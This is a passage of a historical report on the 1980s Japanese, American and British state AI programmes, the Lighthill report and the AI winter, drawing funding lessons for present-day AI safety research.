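# What the 1980s State AI Programmes Teach About Keeping Safety Research Alive When AI Funding Falls

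## Background on state AI programmes, AI winters and safety research

In 1982 and 1983 three governments began large programmes to build computers that could reason. Japan started first, with the Fifth Generation project. The United States followed with Strategic Computing, run by DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, and Britain with the Alvey Programme. All three fell short of what their founders had promised, and in the late 1980s funding for artificial intelligence (AI) and faith in it dropped steeply. Researchers call such a drop after disappointed expectations an AI winter.

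### Expert systems and logic programming

Much of the excitement of the early 1980s came from the expert system, a program that applies if-then rules from human specialists to a narrow problem. A toy system for car trouble might hold two rules:

- If the headlights are dim and the engine turns over slowly, then the battery is weak.
- If the battery is weak and more than five years old, then replace it.

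A separate piece of software, the inference engine, does the reasoning. It can work forwards from the facts. Given dim lights, a slow engine and a six-year-old battery, it applies the first rule, records that the battery is weak, and can then apply the second. It can also start from the question of whether to replace the battery, find the rule with that conclusion, and work back until it has to ask the owner about the headlights. Senator (2026), in *Implications for AI Research*, treats this separation of rules from inference engine as a key design feature. A company could add a hundred rules about gearboxes without changing the inference engine.

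A corroded cable also produces dim lights and a slow engine, but neither rule covers cables, so the toy system recommends a new battery. Practitioners called this brittleness, meaning that a system's answers became unreliable near the limits of its rules.

In logic programming, the programmer writes facts and rules as logical statements, and the computer answers a question by searching for a proof. In Prolog, the best-known such language, a programmer can state that Anna is Ben's parent and Ben is Clara's parent, add the rule that a parent's parent is a grandparent, and ask who Clara's grandparent is.

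Around 1980, expert systems and logic programming both looked ready for large investments. Expert systems were already doing specialised work. R1 configured minicomputers for the Digital Equipment Corporation, MYCIN diagnosed illnesses from symptoms, and PROSPECTOR helped to locate metal deposits. General methods of reasoning had failed to cope with real problems for two decades, but it seemed that expert systems could be improved simply by doing more interviews to get more rules. Logic programming appealed to planners because the search for a proof splits into branches that separate processors can explore at the same time, so a government could hope to buy intelligence by paying for parallel hardware. Companies were investing too, and Senator puts commercial investment in expert systems at about $1 billion in 1985 alone.

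### The Lighthill report

British planners had already seen AI lose favour once. In 1972 the Science Research Council, which funded academic science in Britain, faced a growing number of applications for AI grants and asked Sir James Lighthill for a personal view of the field. Lighthill was an eminent applied mathematician at Cambridge who did not work on AI. He spent thirty-nine days on the job and charged £491.40, according to his papers, which Agar examined in *What is science for?* (2020).

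The council published Lighthill (1973), *Artificial Intelligence*, together with replies from other scientists. Lighthill divided the field into three categories. Category A was advanced automation, such as machines that read print. Category C was the use of computers to study the brain and nervous system. Category B, for "bridge", was meant to join the two into a general science of intelligence, above all by building robots. He saw achievements in A and C and expected them to develop separately, while B would decline. One of his main technical criticisms was the combinatorial explosion. If a program must choose among ten options at each step, there are ten billion possible sequences after ten steps, so a method that works on a small puzzle can be useless on a real task, and a faster computer can handle only a step or two more.

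This verdict may not have been fully independent. Agar found that the council had given Lighthill a preliminary steer, but also that his criticisms followed from his lifelong belief that the best research stays close to practical problems. The historian Thomas Haigh argues more bluntly, in *There Was No 'First AI Winter'* in Communications of the ACM, that the council wanted grounds for withdrawing money from Donald Michie's laboratory at Edinburgh, the country's most important AI centre.

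The Lighthill report praised a good deal of AI work, so its text alone can't explain the damage it did. *Lighthill 17 years on* (Lam, 1990) offers an explanation. Lam was a civil servant who sat on a government research board while also serving on a jury. He noticed that in both groups, well-meaning people with no settled opinion waited for somebody to voice a strong one, then formed a consensus around it. In his account, Lighthill supplied the strong opinion on AI, and it most influenced the majority who had never read the report. If Lam is right, research can lose its funding because of its reputation, and a careful rebuttal in print does little to prevent that.

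British attitudes to AI took about a decade to improve after Lighthill's report. Georghiou (2018) recalls in *To every thing there is a season* that by 1981 leading British AI academics were ready to rehabilitate the subject, and that they renamed it intelligent knowledge-based systems (IKBS), partly to avoid association with the report. In 1982 Roger Needham, a Cambridge computer scientist who had broadly agreed with Lighthill in 1973, co-wrote a paper recommending more staff and better facilities for AI at Edinburgh. Lighthill replied that his report had helped AI work there to flourish.

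It is less clear whether the damage spread beyond Britain. Haigh notes that the AI interest group within the Association for Computing Machinery, a large American-based society, grew from 1,241 members in 1973 to 3,500 by mid-1978, supposedly the depths of a first AI winter. That growth is hard to reconcile with a general collapse. It is weak evidence about British grants, though, and people can keep paying a society's dues when their laboratory loses its contract. Haigh accepts that the few elite American laboratories may well have suffered, but he points to another cause, which is that Congress barred DARPA in 1973 from funding research without a direct military purpose. AI probably spread to many more places during the 1970s while some of its richest centres lost ground.

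Those centres were vulnerable because they had few sources of money. DARPA provided most of the American funding for AI from the 1960s through the 1990s, according to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999). A change in DARPA's policy could therefore affect almost every leading group at once.

### The three programmes

Japan's announcement did more to restore AI funding in Britain than any argument about the Lighthill report. According to the minister's statement in Hansard (1983), the official record of Parliament, the government set up the Alvey committee at the request of the computer industry, which feared foreign competition.

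| Programme | Dates | Money | Sponsor | Stated aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth Generation project (Japan) | 1982–1992, with a follow-on to 1995 | Somewhat over ¥50 billion for the main project | Ministry of International Trade and Industry, through ICOT, a Tokyo institute created to run the project | Parallel computers for logic programming |
| Strategic Computing (United States) | 1983–1993 | About $1 billion | DARPA | Machine intelligence, and the hardware for it, for military use |
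| Alvey Programme (Britain) | 1983–1988 as planned | £350 million | Trade and defence ministries and the science research council | Joint research by firms and universities to keep British information technology competitive |

Only the British total includes industry's share. Elektor's *Computers of tomorrow* (1986) lists £200 million from government and £150 million from companies. The Japanese and American totals are public money, although Japanese firms also lent ICOT many of its researchers. The Alvey committee had wanted the state to pay 90 per cent of the cost of some projects. Ministers refused because, according to Hansard (1984), they thought firms that paid so little would not be committed to the work. Ministers instead capped the state's share at 50 per cent for industrial research.

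All three sums covered more than AI. IKBS was one of several divisions in Alvey, which also paid for microchips, software engineering and better ways for people to use computers. A good part of the Japanese and American money went on hardware.

### The origin of the term "AI winter"

In August 1984, with all three programmes under way, a panel at the annual conference of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) in Austin, Texas, discussed whether the boom would end badly. *The Dark Ages of AI* (1985), by McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, records the discussion. Drew McDermott of Yale chaired the panel. The speakers were Roger Schank of Yale, the journalist Mitchell Waldrop of *Science*, Ron Ohlander of DARPA, B. Chandrasekaran of Ohio State University and John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon. Marvin Minsky, a founder of the field at MIT, was not on the panel, although popular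 histories often credit its warnings to him and Schank. He appears in the printed discussion only in an anecdote Waldrop tells about another meeting that week.

The phrase "AI Winter" was already in use before the panel. Drew McDermott described a worst case five years off in which Strategic Computing collapses, the Fifth Generation and every start-up fail, and researchers hurriedly rename their projects. He thought this outcome unlikely, but said that "some" already called it the AI Winter, an echo of "nuclear winter".

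The speakers disagreed about how a winter might come. Schank dismissed the press as irrelevant and worried about large companies, which he said were staffing AI groups with people who had read a book or two. He expected these groups to disappoint and company presidents to then complain to officials far above DARPA. John McDermott doubted that a winter would come. He argued that people whose hopes had been too high would learn more about the technology and keep paying for it as long as some systems proved useful. When an audience member asked for expert systems in successful use other than R1, which John McDermott had built himself, he named several but could not say how much their owners used them or what the systems saved.

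Ohlander was the most confident. Another questioner reminded him that DARPA had funded speech understanding in the early 1970s, judged it a failure and cut it back severely. Ohlander thought newer projects had crowded out the speech work, and said "the chances of that same kind of thing happening again are nil".

Schank also worried about the effects of the boom itself. A DARPA official had told him the agency had more research money than there were scientists to spend it, while companies were hiring scientists away to build products. So a field can lose its basic research at the height of a boom, well before funders cut their budgets.

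A "hype cycle" is broader than a winter. It is a run of rising expectations, disappointment and partial recovery around a technology. The best-known version, from the consultancy Gartner, goes from an initial trigger to a peak of inflated expectations, falls into a trough of disillusionment, then climbs to a plateau of productive use. It charts expectations, which funding may not follow closely. Senator thinks a boom can also deflate slowly or turn out to be justified. He also notes that during AI winters researchers keep the term "AI" out of their proposals, as the British had done with IKBS. Any count of AI funding in a bad year therefore misses some work that continues under another name.

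### The fall of the Lisp machines

The first large downturn came in the hardware market. American AI researchers wrote most of their programs in Lisp, a language that stores everything, including programs, as lists, so that one program can inspect and change another. A computer running Lisp must keep clearing from memory the lists that a program no longer uses, which ordinary machines of the 1970s did slowly. Symbolics, Lisp Machines Inc., Texas Instruments and Xerox therefore sold Lisp machines, expensive workstations built to run the language well.

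The market for specialised AI computers collapsed in 1987. Sun and Apollo were selling general-purpose workstations to a much larger group of engineers, which let them improve their products faster than any maker of AI computers. Once these cheaper machines ran Lisp well enough, few buyers had a reason to choose a specialised one. An industry worth about half a billion dollars disappeared in roughly a year. Ohlander had foreseen that some of the machine makers would fail, but the main cause was the falling price of ordinary computers, which had little to do with whether AI programs worked.

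The collapse affected all three state programmes. ICOT was designing its own special-purpose machines for logic programming and faced the same competition from cheap general-purpose computers. Strategic Computing's contractors had written much of their software on Lisp machines. Britain's IKBS projects needed companies to buy expert systems, and the collapse came just as buyers were finding out how much those systems cost to maintain.

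### Safety research, then and now

Safety research here means work on making AI systems behave as intended (alignment) and on testing what they can and will do (evaluation). No such field existed in the 1980s. Its nearest equivalents were mathematical proofs that a program meets its specification, official security ratings for computers, checks on the rules inside expert systems, and shared tests for speech recognisers. At the 1984 panel, Waldrop asked AI researchers to take some responsibility for the effects of their work, as people expected physicists to do over arms control and chemists over toxic waste. None of the other panellists takes up the suggestion in the printed discussion.

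Every lesson from the period is therefore an analogy, and the analogy is weakest on funding. Much of the older work did not depend on AI budgets. Within Alvey, for instance, software engineering was a separate division from IKBS, so research on dependable programs could continue even if AI lost support. Safety research in 2026 is explicitly labelled as AI research and is much less separate from AI budgets.

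When AI funding falls, what determines whether research on testing AI systems and making them behave as intended continues? How much of the answer from the 1980s still applies to a field that is now funded differently?

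## Japan's Fifth Generation project, 1982–1995

From 1979 to 1981, a committee of researchers from universities, government laboratories and companies held more than a hundred meetings to plan the Fifth Generation project for Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI). It settled on a prototype computer with about a thousand processors, which would make between 100 million and a billion logical inferences per second (LIPS), each roughly one step in a proof. This history comes from an article by Koichi Furukawa, a computer scientist who worked on the project, which Kahaner (1993) reprinted in *Fifth Generation Computer System (FGCS) summary*. By Furukawa's account, Japanese computers had caught up with foreign ones, and MITI now wanted riskier research that would contribute to science worldwide.

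### Borrowed staff and yearly budgets

In 1982 MITI and the computer companies set up ICOT to run the project for about ten years. ICOT's research leaders mostly stayed throughout, but most of its other researchers were on three-year loans from the companies. Gaines's *Perspectives on Fifth Generation Computing* counts 40 researchers on loan near the start. Ishikawa's *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (1993) puts the workforce at around 100 young engineers.

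David Warren, a logic programming specialist at the University of Bristol, thought the loans were a handicap. His *Evaluation of the FGCS Project* pointed out that ICOT could not choose most of its staff and could not keep them, while comparable institutes in Europe and America could do both. But the loans did spread skills. Bibel's *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project* (1992) called the arrangement "extremely clever" because hundreds of young researchers learned the latest methods and took them back to their companies and universities. The loans also meant that when ICOT closed, most of its people had an employer to go back to.

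The plan had three stages. JIPDEC's *Japan Computer Quarterly* (1993), published by the computing centre that had organised the planning for MITI, gives the budget for each:

| Stage | Fiscal years | Budget | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | 1982–1984 | ¥8.3 billion | Basic technologies |
| Intermediate | 1985–1988 | ¥21.6 billion | Small and medium-sized subsystems |
| Final | 1989–1992 | ¥24.3 billion | Complete prototype, then a year of evaluation and improvement |

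The final stage was meant to last three years, but MITI added a fourth. MITI provided all the funding in the table, which totals almost exactly the ¥54.15 billion (about $417 million) that Ishikawa reports.

MITI had to negotiate the project's budget with the Ministry of Finance every year, and ICOT stated in *R&D History of the FGCS Project* that each stage's funding would depend on what the previous one had achieved. The budget still rose from ¥5.6 billion in 1987, the year the Lisp machine market collapsed, to ¥7.2 billion in 1991. A long state programme with a fixed end date apparently protected Japanese researchers from a crash that hurt American companies. The budget then halved in 1992, the last year.

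Spending fell short of at least one announcement. When MITI approved the final stage, Tech Monitor reported that the ministry would provide about $240 million between 1989 and 1992. JIPDEC's figures for those four years come to about $161 million at the exchange rates it used, or $174 million at the later rate of ¥140 to the dollar throughout. The same news report said the project would produce a machine with 1,000 processors that could interpret human speech and run 500 times as fast as the best mainframes. According to the IPSJ Computer Museum's *Start of the 5th Generation Computer Project for Knowledge-Based Information Processing*, ICOT built five models of its parallel machine, the largest with 512 processors.

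### The bet on parallel inference

ICOT began with Prolog. It designed a workstation, the PSI, to run the language and made about 100 of the first model so that its researchers would have a common tool. But the plan depended on parallel processing, and programmers had no way in Prolog to describe several processes that run at once and wait for each other's results.

ICOT therefore moved to concurrent logic programming, in which each rule has a condition called a guard. When several rules might apply, the program checks their guards, commits to one rule whose guard holds, and discards the rest. If the data needed for the check have not arrived, that process waits while others continue. Kazunori Ueda of ICOT designed a language of this kind, Guarded Horn Clauses, which became the core of KL1, the language for all of ICOT's parallel machines. ICOT wrote most of an operating system in KL1, about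 133,000 lines of code.

The drawback was that a program could no longer go back and try another rule. Suppose Clara's parents are Ben and Dora, and the only grandparent on record is Anna, Ben's mother. Asked for a grandparent of Clara's, Prolog might try Dora first, find nothing, then go back and try Ben. A program that has committed to Dora fails unless the programmer has written out the search by hand. Warren argued that ICOT had given up much of what made logic programming attractive, because users now had to organise both the search and the parallelism themselves. If a problem needed enough computation to justify that effort, he thought a programmer would do better to start with fast code in a low-level language. Warren was not a neutral critic, because his own group was building a rival system, Andorra-I, that found opportunities for parallel work automatically.

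The parallel machine was an engineering success. Warren recalled that the best Prolog systems ran at about 40,000 LIPS when Japan announced the project, and ICOT's machine exceeded 100 million. It was more than a thousand times faster, even allowing for his remark that an inference in KL1 does slightly less than one in Prolog. *The Japanese National Fifth Generation Project* (Feigenbaum and Shrobe, 1993) gives 150 million. Both figures are near the bottom of the range the planners had set.

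But ordinary computers had improved even faster, as the makers of Lisp machines had already learned. Warren found that by 1992 advanced commercial processors at least matched the PSI at running logic programs. He thought commercial parallel computers might come close to ICOT's largest machines if someone moved ICOT's software onto them. Bibel accepted that general-purpose machines could catch up while a specialised one was still in development, but he expected specialised hardware to win eventually.

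Custom hardware also made it harder to find another sponsor. ICOT's software ran properly only on ICOT's machines, so few outsiders could try it. Warren wanted his group to collaborate with ICOT after 1992, but the British government would support such research only if industry paid half. He doubted that any British company would pay for work tied to machines it could not buy.

### The June 1992 evaluation

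ICOT organised the review itself. Its *Guide to the FGCS Project Evaluation Workshop* (1992) describes a closed meeting on 3 June, from 4 to 9:30 p.m., at the Tokyo hotel hosting the project's final conference. Kazuhiro Fuchi, ICOT's scientific director, chaired the meeting. The overseas guests were scientists who had "cooperated and encouraged" the project, and ICOT said it would use their comments in a final evaluation report.

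Many of these guests had a personal stake. In *FGCS Project Evaluation Report* (1992), Keith Clark of Imperial College London declared a "vested interest" as one of the originators of concurrent logic programming. He believed that he, his colleague Steve Gregory and Ehud Shapiro had helped convince ICOT to adopt it. Shapiro was also a reviewer. Hervé Gallaire had directed a European laboratory with similar aims, and Philip Treleaven had briefly worked at ICOT. Tick disclosed in *ICOT Evaluation Report* (1992) that he had spent a year there on a grant. Bibel, who had shared Fuchi's vision since 1979, conceded that readers might consider him biased and asked what was wrong with that.

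Shapiro (1992) gives the frankest description of the evening, calling it "well-orchestrated psychological warfare" against the two MITI officials present. Members of what he named the "Logic Programming Mafia" stood up one after another, praised the project and urged the officials to extend ICOT's life. As far as Shapiro knew, nobody had coordinated the speeches, and he wondered whether the shared opinion might just be sensible. He then made much the same request, warning that without ICOT's support the software would "simply die".

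The written reports contain plenty of praise for the project. Bibel judged it "an outstanding success". Treleaven's *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project* called it a "major success", more for drawing Japanese companies into software and persuading European governments to fund joint research between industry and universities than for its machines.

The criticism in the same reports is more informative because these reviewers had good reason to leave it out. Warren thought ICOT had put too much effort into hardware and operating systems and too little into the knowledge-processing applications that were its original purpose. According to Shapiro, most speakers agreed that the hardware would matter less in the long run than the software, and some called the hardware investment a mistake. Gallaire, in *Report on FGCS Project*, had never expected the grand plan to succeed,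 but he had expected the technology to be in use by the end. He found little such use, and was disappointed that Japan's computer makers, which had supplied ICOT's staff, did not appear to be adopting the results.

Bibel set out four ways to judge the project and chose to ask how the world differed from one without it. He declined to check the results against the 1981 plan, measure them against public expectations, or look for economic returns. He admitted that the project would count as "a total failure" by the economic standard, since its economic impact was probably close to zero. His question is reasonable for basic research, but it is the hardest of the four to answer, because nobody can observe what would have happened without the project.

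The same difficulty affects the technical claims. Bibel was impressed by how much parallel software ICOT had written in about two and a half years, and treated this as proof that logic makes programmers more productive "by orders of magnitude". But no team had written the same software by conventional means for comparison. Shapiro concluded that ICOT's applications showed that the approach was practical, but not that it was superior. Clark believed ICOT's own two-page summary of its achievements, but considered it unproven to the world outside Japan.

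Warren and Gallaire both asked for the missing comparisons. Warren wanted to know whether applications performed better than they would have with other methods and similar effort. Gallaire suggested building an ordinary program, such as a payroll package, and comparing its cost, speed, development time and ease of maintenance with those of conventional software. Both were sympathetic to the project, but after ten years and more than ¥50 billion, they were still asking for a test that could have shown the ministry whether its central bet was right.

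Alain Michard, a reviewer from outside the field, handled international scientific relations at the French computing institute INRIA and had never dealt directly with ICOT before. In *Report for the Evaluation of the FGCS Project* (1992), he praised the parallel machine but was less impressed by the applications, because he thought other groups had done similar things on ordinary computers. Yet he too wanted the work to continue, and asked MITI to guarantee a team to maintain the software for several years, perhaps ten. His support suggests that the pleas for an extension had a practical basis beyond protecting the project's income, since outside researchers would be unwise to build on a system that might soon have nobody to repair it.

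### What survived after 1993

In April 1993 ICOT began a two-year follow-on project, which it described as an attempt to combine its technology with existing computers and spread it as a basis for later research. MITI had already decided to give the software away, but the software was of limited use to people without ICOT's machines. A version of KL1 ran on ordinary Unix computers, but it was useful mainly for learning the language and could not run the large programs. According to Kahaner, ICOT planned a Unix version ten times as fast for September 1993 and one for parallel Unix machines in 1994.

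This was the work the reviewers had recommended, on a shorter schedule than some of them wanted. Bibel had suggested keeping ICOT for around five years. Shapiro had also proposed that ICOT pay about fifty research groups around the world ¥10 million a year each, for two or three years, to use the software to build applications they needed themselves. The total of ¥500 million a year was about 7 per cent of ICOT's peak budget. Shapiro expected these users to find faults, force ICOT to write proper documentation, and build experience that did not depend on any one institute. Furukawa's outline of the follow-on project covers the move to Unix but includes no such grants.

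The follow-on project ended in March 1995. A small successor, the Research Institute for Advanced Information Technology (AITEC), then promoted the results under JIPDEC until the 1998 fiscal year. The FGCS Digital Archive holds papers and software from all seventeen years, with a warning that some of the programs no longer run on current computers. Two of the parallel machines went to the National Science Museum in Tokyo.

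The engineers trained by the project were a more lasting result than its software. In June 1992 The New York Times, in a story that Watkins reprints in *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan*, reported that the project had trained hundreds and perhaps thousands of engineers in advanced computer science. Gallaire expected Japanese companies to draw heavily on these skills once they wanted designers for parallel systems. Nakamura and Shibuya (1996), in *Japan's technology policy*, also argue that the research ICOT started became self-sustaining, whereas most state-funded projects wither when government money stops. This is compatible with the reviewers' fears, because researchers who returned to companies and universities could pursue separate ideas, but the integrated system of machines, language and operating system lost the permanent team it needed.

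As ICOT's main project was ending, MITI was starting another ambitious computing project, Real World Computing. Treleaven, who had read its planning documents, wrote that replacing every reference to logic in the Fifth Generation plan with neural networks would make the two plans almost identical. Neural networks, which learn from examples instead of written rules, had not seemed a realistic option when ICOT chose logic. The new project was little comfort to logic programmers, because MITI still believed in large programmes for intelligent computers but had moved on to a different method. A line of research can therefore lose its main source of money even when the field around it keeps its funding.

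### The dispute over whether the project failed

The New York Times story described the project as "fizzling to a close" after missing many of its goals and producing little that Japan's computer industry wanted. Nakamura and Shibuya reply that MITI wanted to fund basic research that would benefit the international community, not to make Japanese industry more competitive, and that it succeeded. The historian Colin Garvey, writing in the *Pacific Historical Review*, agrees that the project planned no commercial products. He argues that American experts portrayed it as an economic threat, and that governments elsewhere believed them and funded their own AI programmes.

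The early announcements partly support this defence. Gaines records that ICOT's stated purpose included contributing "to the benefit of all humankind". After a 1982 visit, Shapiro wrote that Japan planned to share its results and wanted to refute the accusation that it only exploited foreign knowledge. The press also caused some of the confusion. Gaines complained that reporters mixed up the Fifth Generation with a separate MITI project for conventional supercomputers, which did aim to compete in an established world market.

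But the announcements promised more than basic research. Tohru Moto-oka of Tokyo University, who chaired ICOT's main committee, said of the planned systems that "intelligence will be greatly improved to match that of a human being". Shapiro's 1982 report gave the ultimate goal as integrated systems "suitable for the major computer applications of the next decade". ICOT did not come near matching human intelligence, and its applications were demonstrations that customers were not using. According to Bibel, the original report had included a grand vision "for political reasons", and the public mistook it for the project's targets. If so, MITI had itself invited the mistake. Warren thought no project could have met the resulting expectations.

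Nakamura and Shibuya are right that weak sales do not prove failure. ICOT met the lower end of its speed target and trained a generation of researchers, but it fell well short of its founders' claims about intelligence and practical use. The shortfall in practical use probably mattered most for the research itself. Feigenbaum and Shrobe report that the computer manufacturers, which were ICOT's members and owners, became disenchanted because ICOT produced no stream of applications that their customers found effective and relied on a language outside the mainstream. Those companies were the obvious candidates to continue the work after MITI stopped funding it.

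## The United States' Strategic Computing programme, 1983–1993

Congress never asked DARPA to account for what its $1 billion Strategic Computing programme had achieved. The fullest history is Roland and Shiman's *Strategic Computing* (2002). DARPA commissioned the book but later withdrew its funding. An office director feared that a favourable history would look like a whitewash and that the agency's enemies would use an unfavourable one against it. Roland and Shiman therefore had little reason to flatter DARPA, but they never got the full access to its records that it had promised.

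### The pyramid and the timetable

Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's computing office, drafted the first plan in 1982. He had helped to design the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet. Kahn believed that microchips, parallel computers and AI were all ready to advance quickly if somebody paid for the research. In the final plan, of October 1983, DARPA drew the programme as a pyramid. From the base upwards, its layers were:

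1. Infrastructure, such as networks, research computers and a service that turned researchers' designs into working chips.
2. Microelectronics, meaning faster chips that could also survive radiation.
3. Parallel computers of several kinds.
4. AI software for vision, speech, written language and expert systems.
5. Three military applications, one for each service.

The programme's applications were an Autonomous Land Vehicle to scout for the army, a Pilot's Associate to advise air force pilots in flight, and a battle management system to help navy commanders plan.

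Kahn cared most about the lower layers. He expected good research to lead to useful products, but thought nobody could predict what they would be or when they would arrive. He liked to compare asking for such predictions to asking the explorers Lewis and Clark what they were going to find. His first draft left most military applications to a later programme.

Robert Cooper, DARPA's director, thought Congress would never pay for that. He had sounded out influential members, who liked the idea but told him that a request for $600 million or more in new money needed a clear, hard-hitting case. People outside computing could understand a robot scout with a delivery date far more easily than a "technology base". When Kahn went into hospital in September 1983, Cooper had Lynn Conway, a chip designer who had just joined DARPA, rewrite the plan around the applications. Kahn agreed to supply the timetables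 Cooper wanted, on condition that nobody's name appeared on the report.

The threat from Japan's Fifth Generation project did more than any other argument to persuade Congress, though neither Cooper nor Kahn had much faith in it. The applications mattered more within the Pentagon, but two members of an official review panel doubted them. One of the two, Frederick Brooks, who had led the software work on IBM's System/360 computers, feared DARPA would end up "wasting a generation of our brightest young scientists" on problems that were not ready to be solved.

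The rewritten plan was flawed because work on all the layers began at about the same time, although the applications needed chips, computers and software that work on the lower layers had yet to produce. Good Science Project, in its account of the three applications, argues that DARPA had no real alternative, because it had used the applications to justify its budget increase and could not wait years to start them. This is probably right about the politics, but the timing meant that engineers had to choose between designing around technology that might never arrive and using whatever they could buy.

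### The Autonomous Land Vehicle

DARPA aimed for a vehicle that could cross 50 kilometres of open country at up to 60 kilometres an hour, find its own way around obstacles, and report what it saw. The agency estimated that vision alone would need a computer running 10 to 100 billion instructions a second, while existing machines ran 30 to 40 million. Clinton Kelly, the engineer in charge, deliberately set a tight schedule to speed up research. He asked vision researchers what milestones were reasonable and, as he recalled, "sort of added twenty percent to them". After the researchers objected, he settled for a schedule that they still considered too hard, though he thought it was too easy.

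In August 1984 DARPA awarded the aerospace company Martin Marietta $10.6 million to build the vehicle. The groups doing the basic vision research signed later. Carnegie Mellon University and the University of Rochester had contracts in January 1985, but MIT did not get one until August, almost two years after the programme's announcement. Three more groups joined well into 1986.

In late 1984 DARPA added a demonstration for May 1985, six months before the first one in the original schedule. Roland and Shiman suggest that the agency may have wanted something to show during the congressional budget hearings. Martin Marietta had to put a vehicle on the road before some of the researchers who would improve it had signed their contracts, so it bought most of the parts off the shelf.

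The vehicle was an eight-wheeled fibreglass box ten feet high, with a colour video camera at the front. One program found the edges of the road in each image and calculated a line of points down the middle. A second program compared these points with those from earlier images and, if they looked consistent, plotted a path. A third program steered along it. When the vision program failed, the vehicle could keep driving on stored data, and the rules of the first demonstration allowed this for up to a quarter of the distance.

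On the day, the vehicle covered 1,016 metres in 1,060 seconds, a slow walking pace. DARPA said this was 100 times faster than any autonomous vehicle had driven before. The vehicle drove 870 metres, or 86 per cent of the course, under visual control. The second program overrode the first on eighteen occasions, mostly for less than a metre. The run was a real achievement for nine months' work, but the course was a fairly straight stretch of paved road at the company's own test site.

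### How demonstrations crowded out research

The next demonstration, in November 1985, required the vehicle to take a sharp curve, stop at a T-junction and make a return trip, without using stored data. In December DARPA added a yearly preview of each coming demonstration. Kelly invited the press to watch the vehicle run. This publicity made the vehicle the best-known part of Strategic Computing and meant that a public failure would be very damaging.

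Road-following was much harder than expected. The vision program mistook tree shadows and patches of fresh asphalt for road edges. In autumn, low sun reflecting off polished pebbles in the road surface also caused errors. No single method worked on every road. One that treated the ground as flat was fast but failed on hills. Another handled uneven ground but failed on curves, and a third handled both but ran too slowly on the vehicle's computers.

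Because a deadline was always close, Martin Marietta worked on whatever the next demonstration required. It made more than 400 test runs in the two months before one demonstration. A subcontractor's program for avoiding obstacles was so specialised for roads that the company could not test it in a car park. Engineers could practise on the demonstration course beforehand and fit the software to it, so passing a demonstration was little evidence of how the vehicle would behave elsewhere.

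DARPA had also wanted the vehicle to serve as a test bed where university groups could try risky ideas, but it was rarely free. The company's computers did not run Unix, the operating system most academics used, and were not connected to the ARPANET, so an experiment required a trip to Denver and more staff time than anyone could spare. Chuck Thorpe of Carnegie Mellon worried that the scientific goals would be "subverted in favor of engineering and demos".

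Carnegie Mellon responded by building its own vehicle, a converted van called Navlab. Ronald Ohlander, the DARPA manager for AI, backed the idea because researchers could test radical designs on a university van and fail without attracting the press. Kelly resisted, fearing the van would take money and attention from his own vehicle. The university had proposed two vans with an option on three more. Budget cuts reduced this to one, which began tests in early 1986 at ten centimetres a second.

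Research did eventually reach the big vehicle. After an overhaul in 1987, it ran Unix and could take other groups' software more easily. That summer, a team from Hughes Aircraft used it for the first cross-country drive in which an autonomous vehicle chose its own route, around gullies, bushes and steep slopes. At its annual demonstration on 5 November, it averaged 14 kilometres an hour and steered around plastic rubbish bins.

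The next day a panel of DARPA officials and researchers visited Denver to review the work. Takeo Kanade of Carnegie Mellon praised the company's efforts but called the programme "too much demo-driven". DARPA dropped the milestones and kept the vehicle as a test bed, at $3–4 million a year. By then few researchers wanted to use it except to collect images to study at home. The army had never asked for a robot vehicle and showed little interest in this one. One officer complained that it was huge, slow and painted white. DARPA cancelled the vehicle in April 1988, days after Kelly left the agency.

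Demonstration pressure wasted research time and narrowed what the vehicle's engineers tried, but DARPA probably would not have had a working robot scout without that pressure either. *ARPA and SCI*, an online review of Roland and Shiman's book, argues that the programme's big failures had little to do with managers, because the computers and methods of the time were too weak. Carnegie Mellon's experience supports this. Its researchers set their own pace, yet as late as 1991 they still thought no single vision system could handle every kind of road.

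The navy's battle management system addressed an easier problem and had a committed user. DARPA set up a test bed beside the Pacific Fleet's headquarters in Hawaii, where officers tried each version on live data and asked for changes. By 1987 an expert system there could complete a fleet readiness task in ninety minutes, compared with fifteen hours for the staff, and the navy used it routinely.

The Pilot's Associate had the air force's enthusiastic support and still failed. In March 1988 Lockheed's version handled a stuck fuel valve and planned an evasive manoeuvre in a simulated cockpit, although Good Science Project notes that it took 180 minutes to do 30 minutes' worth of computation. In both histories, the project then turned from research to building a system for real aircraft. Good Science Project presents this as the air force's choice, but Roland and Shiman report that DARPA ordered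 it under political pressure for quick results, which shocked the air force's scientists. The engineers resorted to conservative technology, and no such system had entered service by the end of the decade. A successful demonstration could therefore damage research if it persuaded officials that the research was finished.

### The budget cuts of 1986

The programme's first financial crisis came from federal budget cuts, not disappointment in AI. Congress cut DARPA's budget in autumn 1985, and that December President Reagan signed the Gramm-Rudman-Hollings Act, which forced automatic spending cuts to reduce the federal deficit. He exempted his missile defence programme, the Strategic Defense Initiative, so other defence research had to absorb its share of the cuts. Between January and July 1986, the combined budget of DARPA's two computing offices fell from $244.5 million to $169.4 million.

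DARPA's managers handled the loss in different ways. Those in charge of AI cut all their projects by similar amounts, and Strategic Computing's AI budget for 1986 fell only from $21.5 million to $19.8 million. The budget for parallel computers fell much further, from nearly $40 million to less than $25 million. Stephen Squires, who managed that work, carried out what he later called a "ruthless triage". He cut the building of prototype machines by less than 4 per cent and everything else by 86 per cent, including general-purpose software, programming tools and performance modelling (predicting how well a design will run). Much of the work he gave up would have helped people to use and assess the machines.

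Squires also found a second sponsor in the Strategic Defense Initiative, the missile defence office, which had kept its funding but was struggling with its own research on parallel computers. He offered advice in exchange for money, and the office paid $15.2 million in 1987 and a total of $209.2 million by 1992. This funded several prototypes and some benchmarking, which measures different computers on the same tasks. Some of the measurement work survived because another agency wanted the results.

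### Schwartz's cuts, 1987–1989

Jack Schwartz, a mathematician from New York University, took over DARPA's computing office in November 1987. By then the market for Lisp machines had collapsed and enthusiasm for expert systems was fading. Schwartz thought AI was possible in principle but far from ready. He said that computers were too slow and that existing methods worked on small problems but failed on large ones. He compared the effort to rowing to the moon, and argued that more money could not produce the missing ideas.

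He also rejected the philosophy behind Strategic Computing. He compared a small agency that picked a distant goal and struggled towards it to a swimmer fighting the current. He preferred to act like a surfer, watching for a technology that was already advancing quickly and then adding money to it, which he called "waiting for the wave". In the late 1980s he thought the wave was parallel computing, a field in which he had done research.

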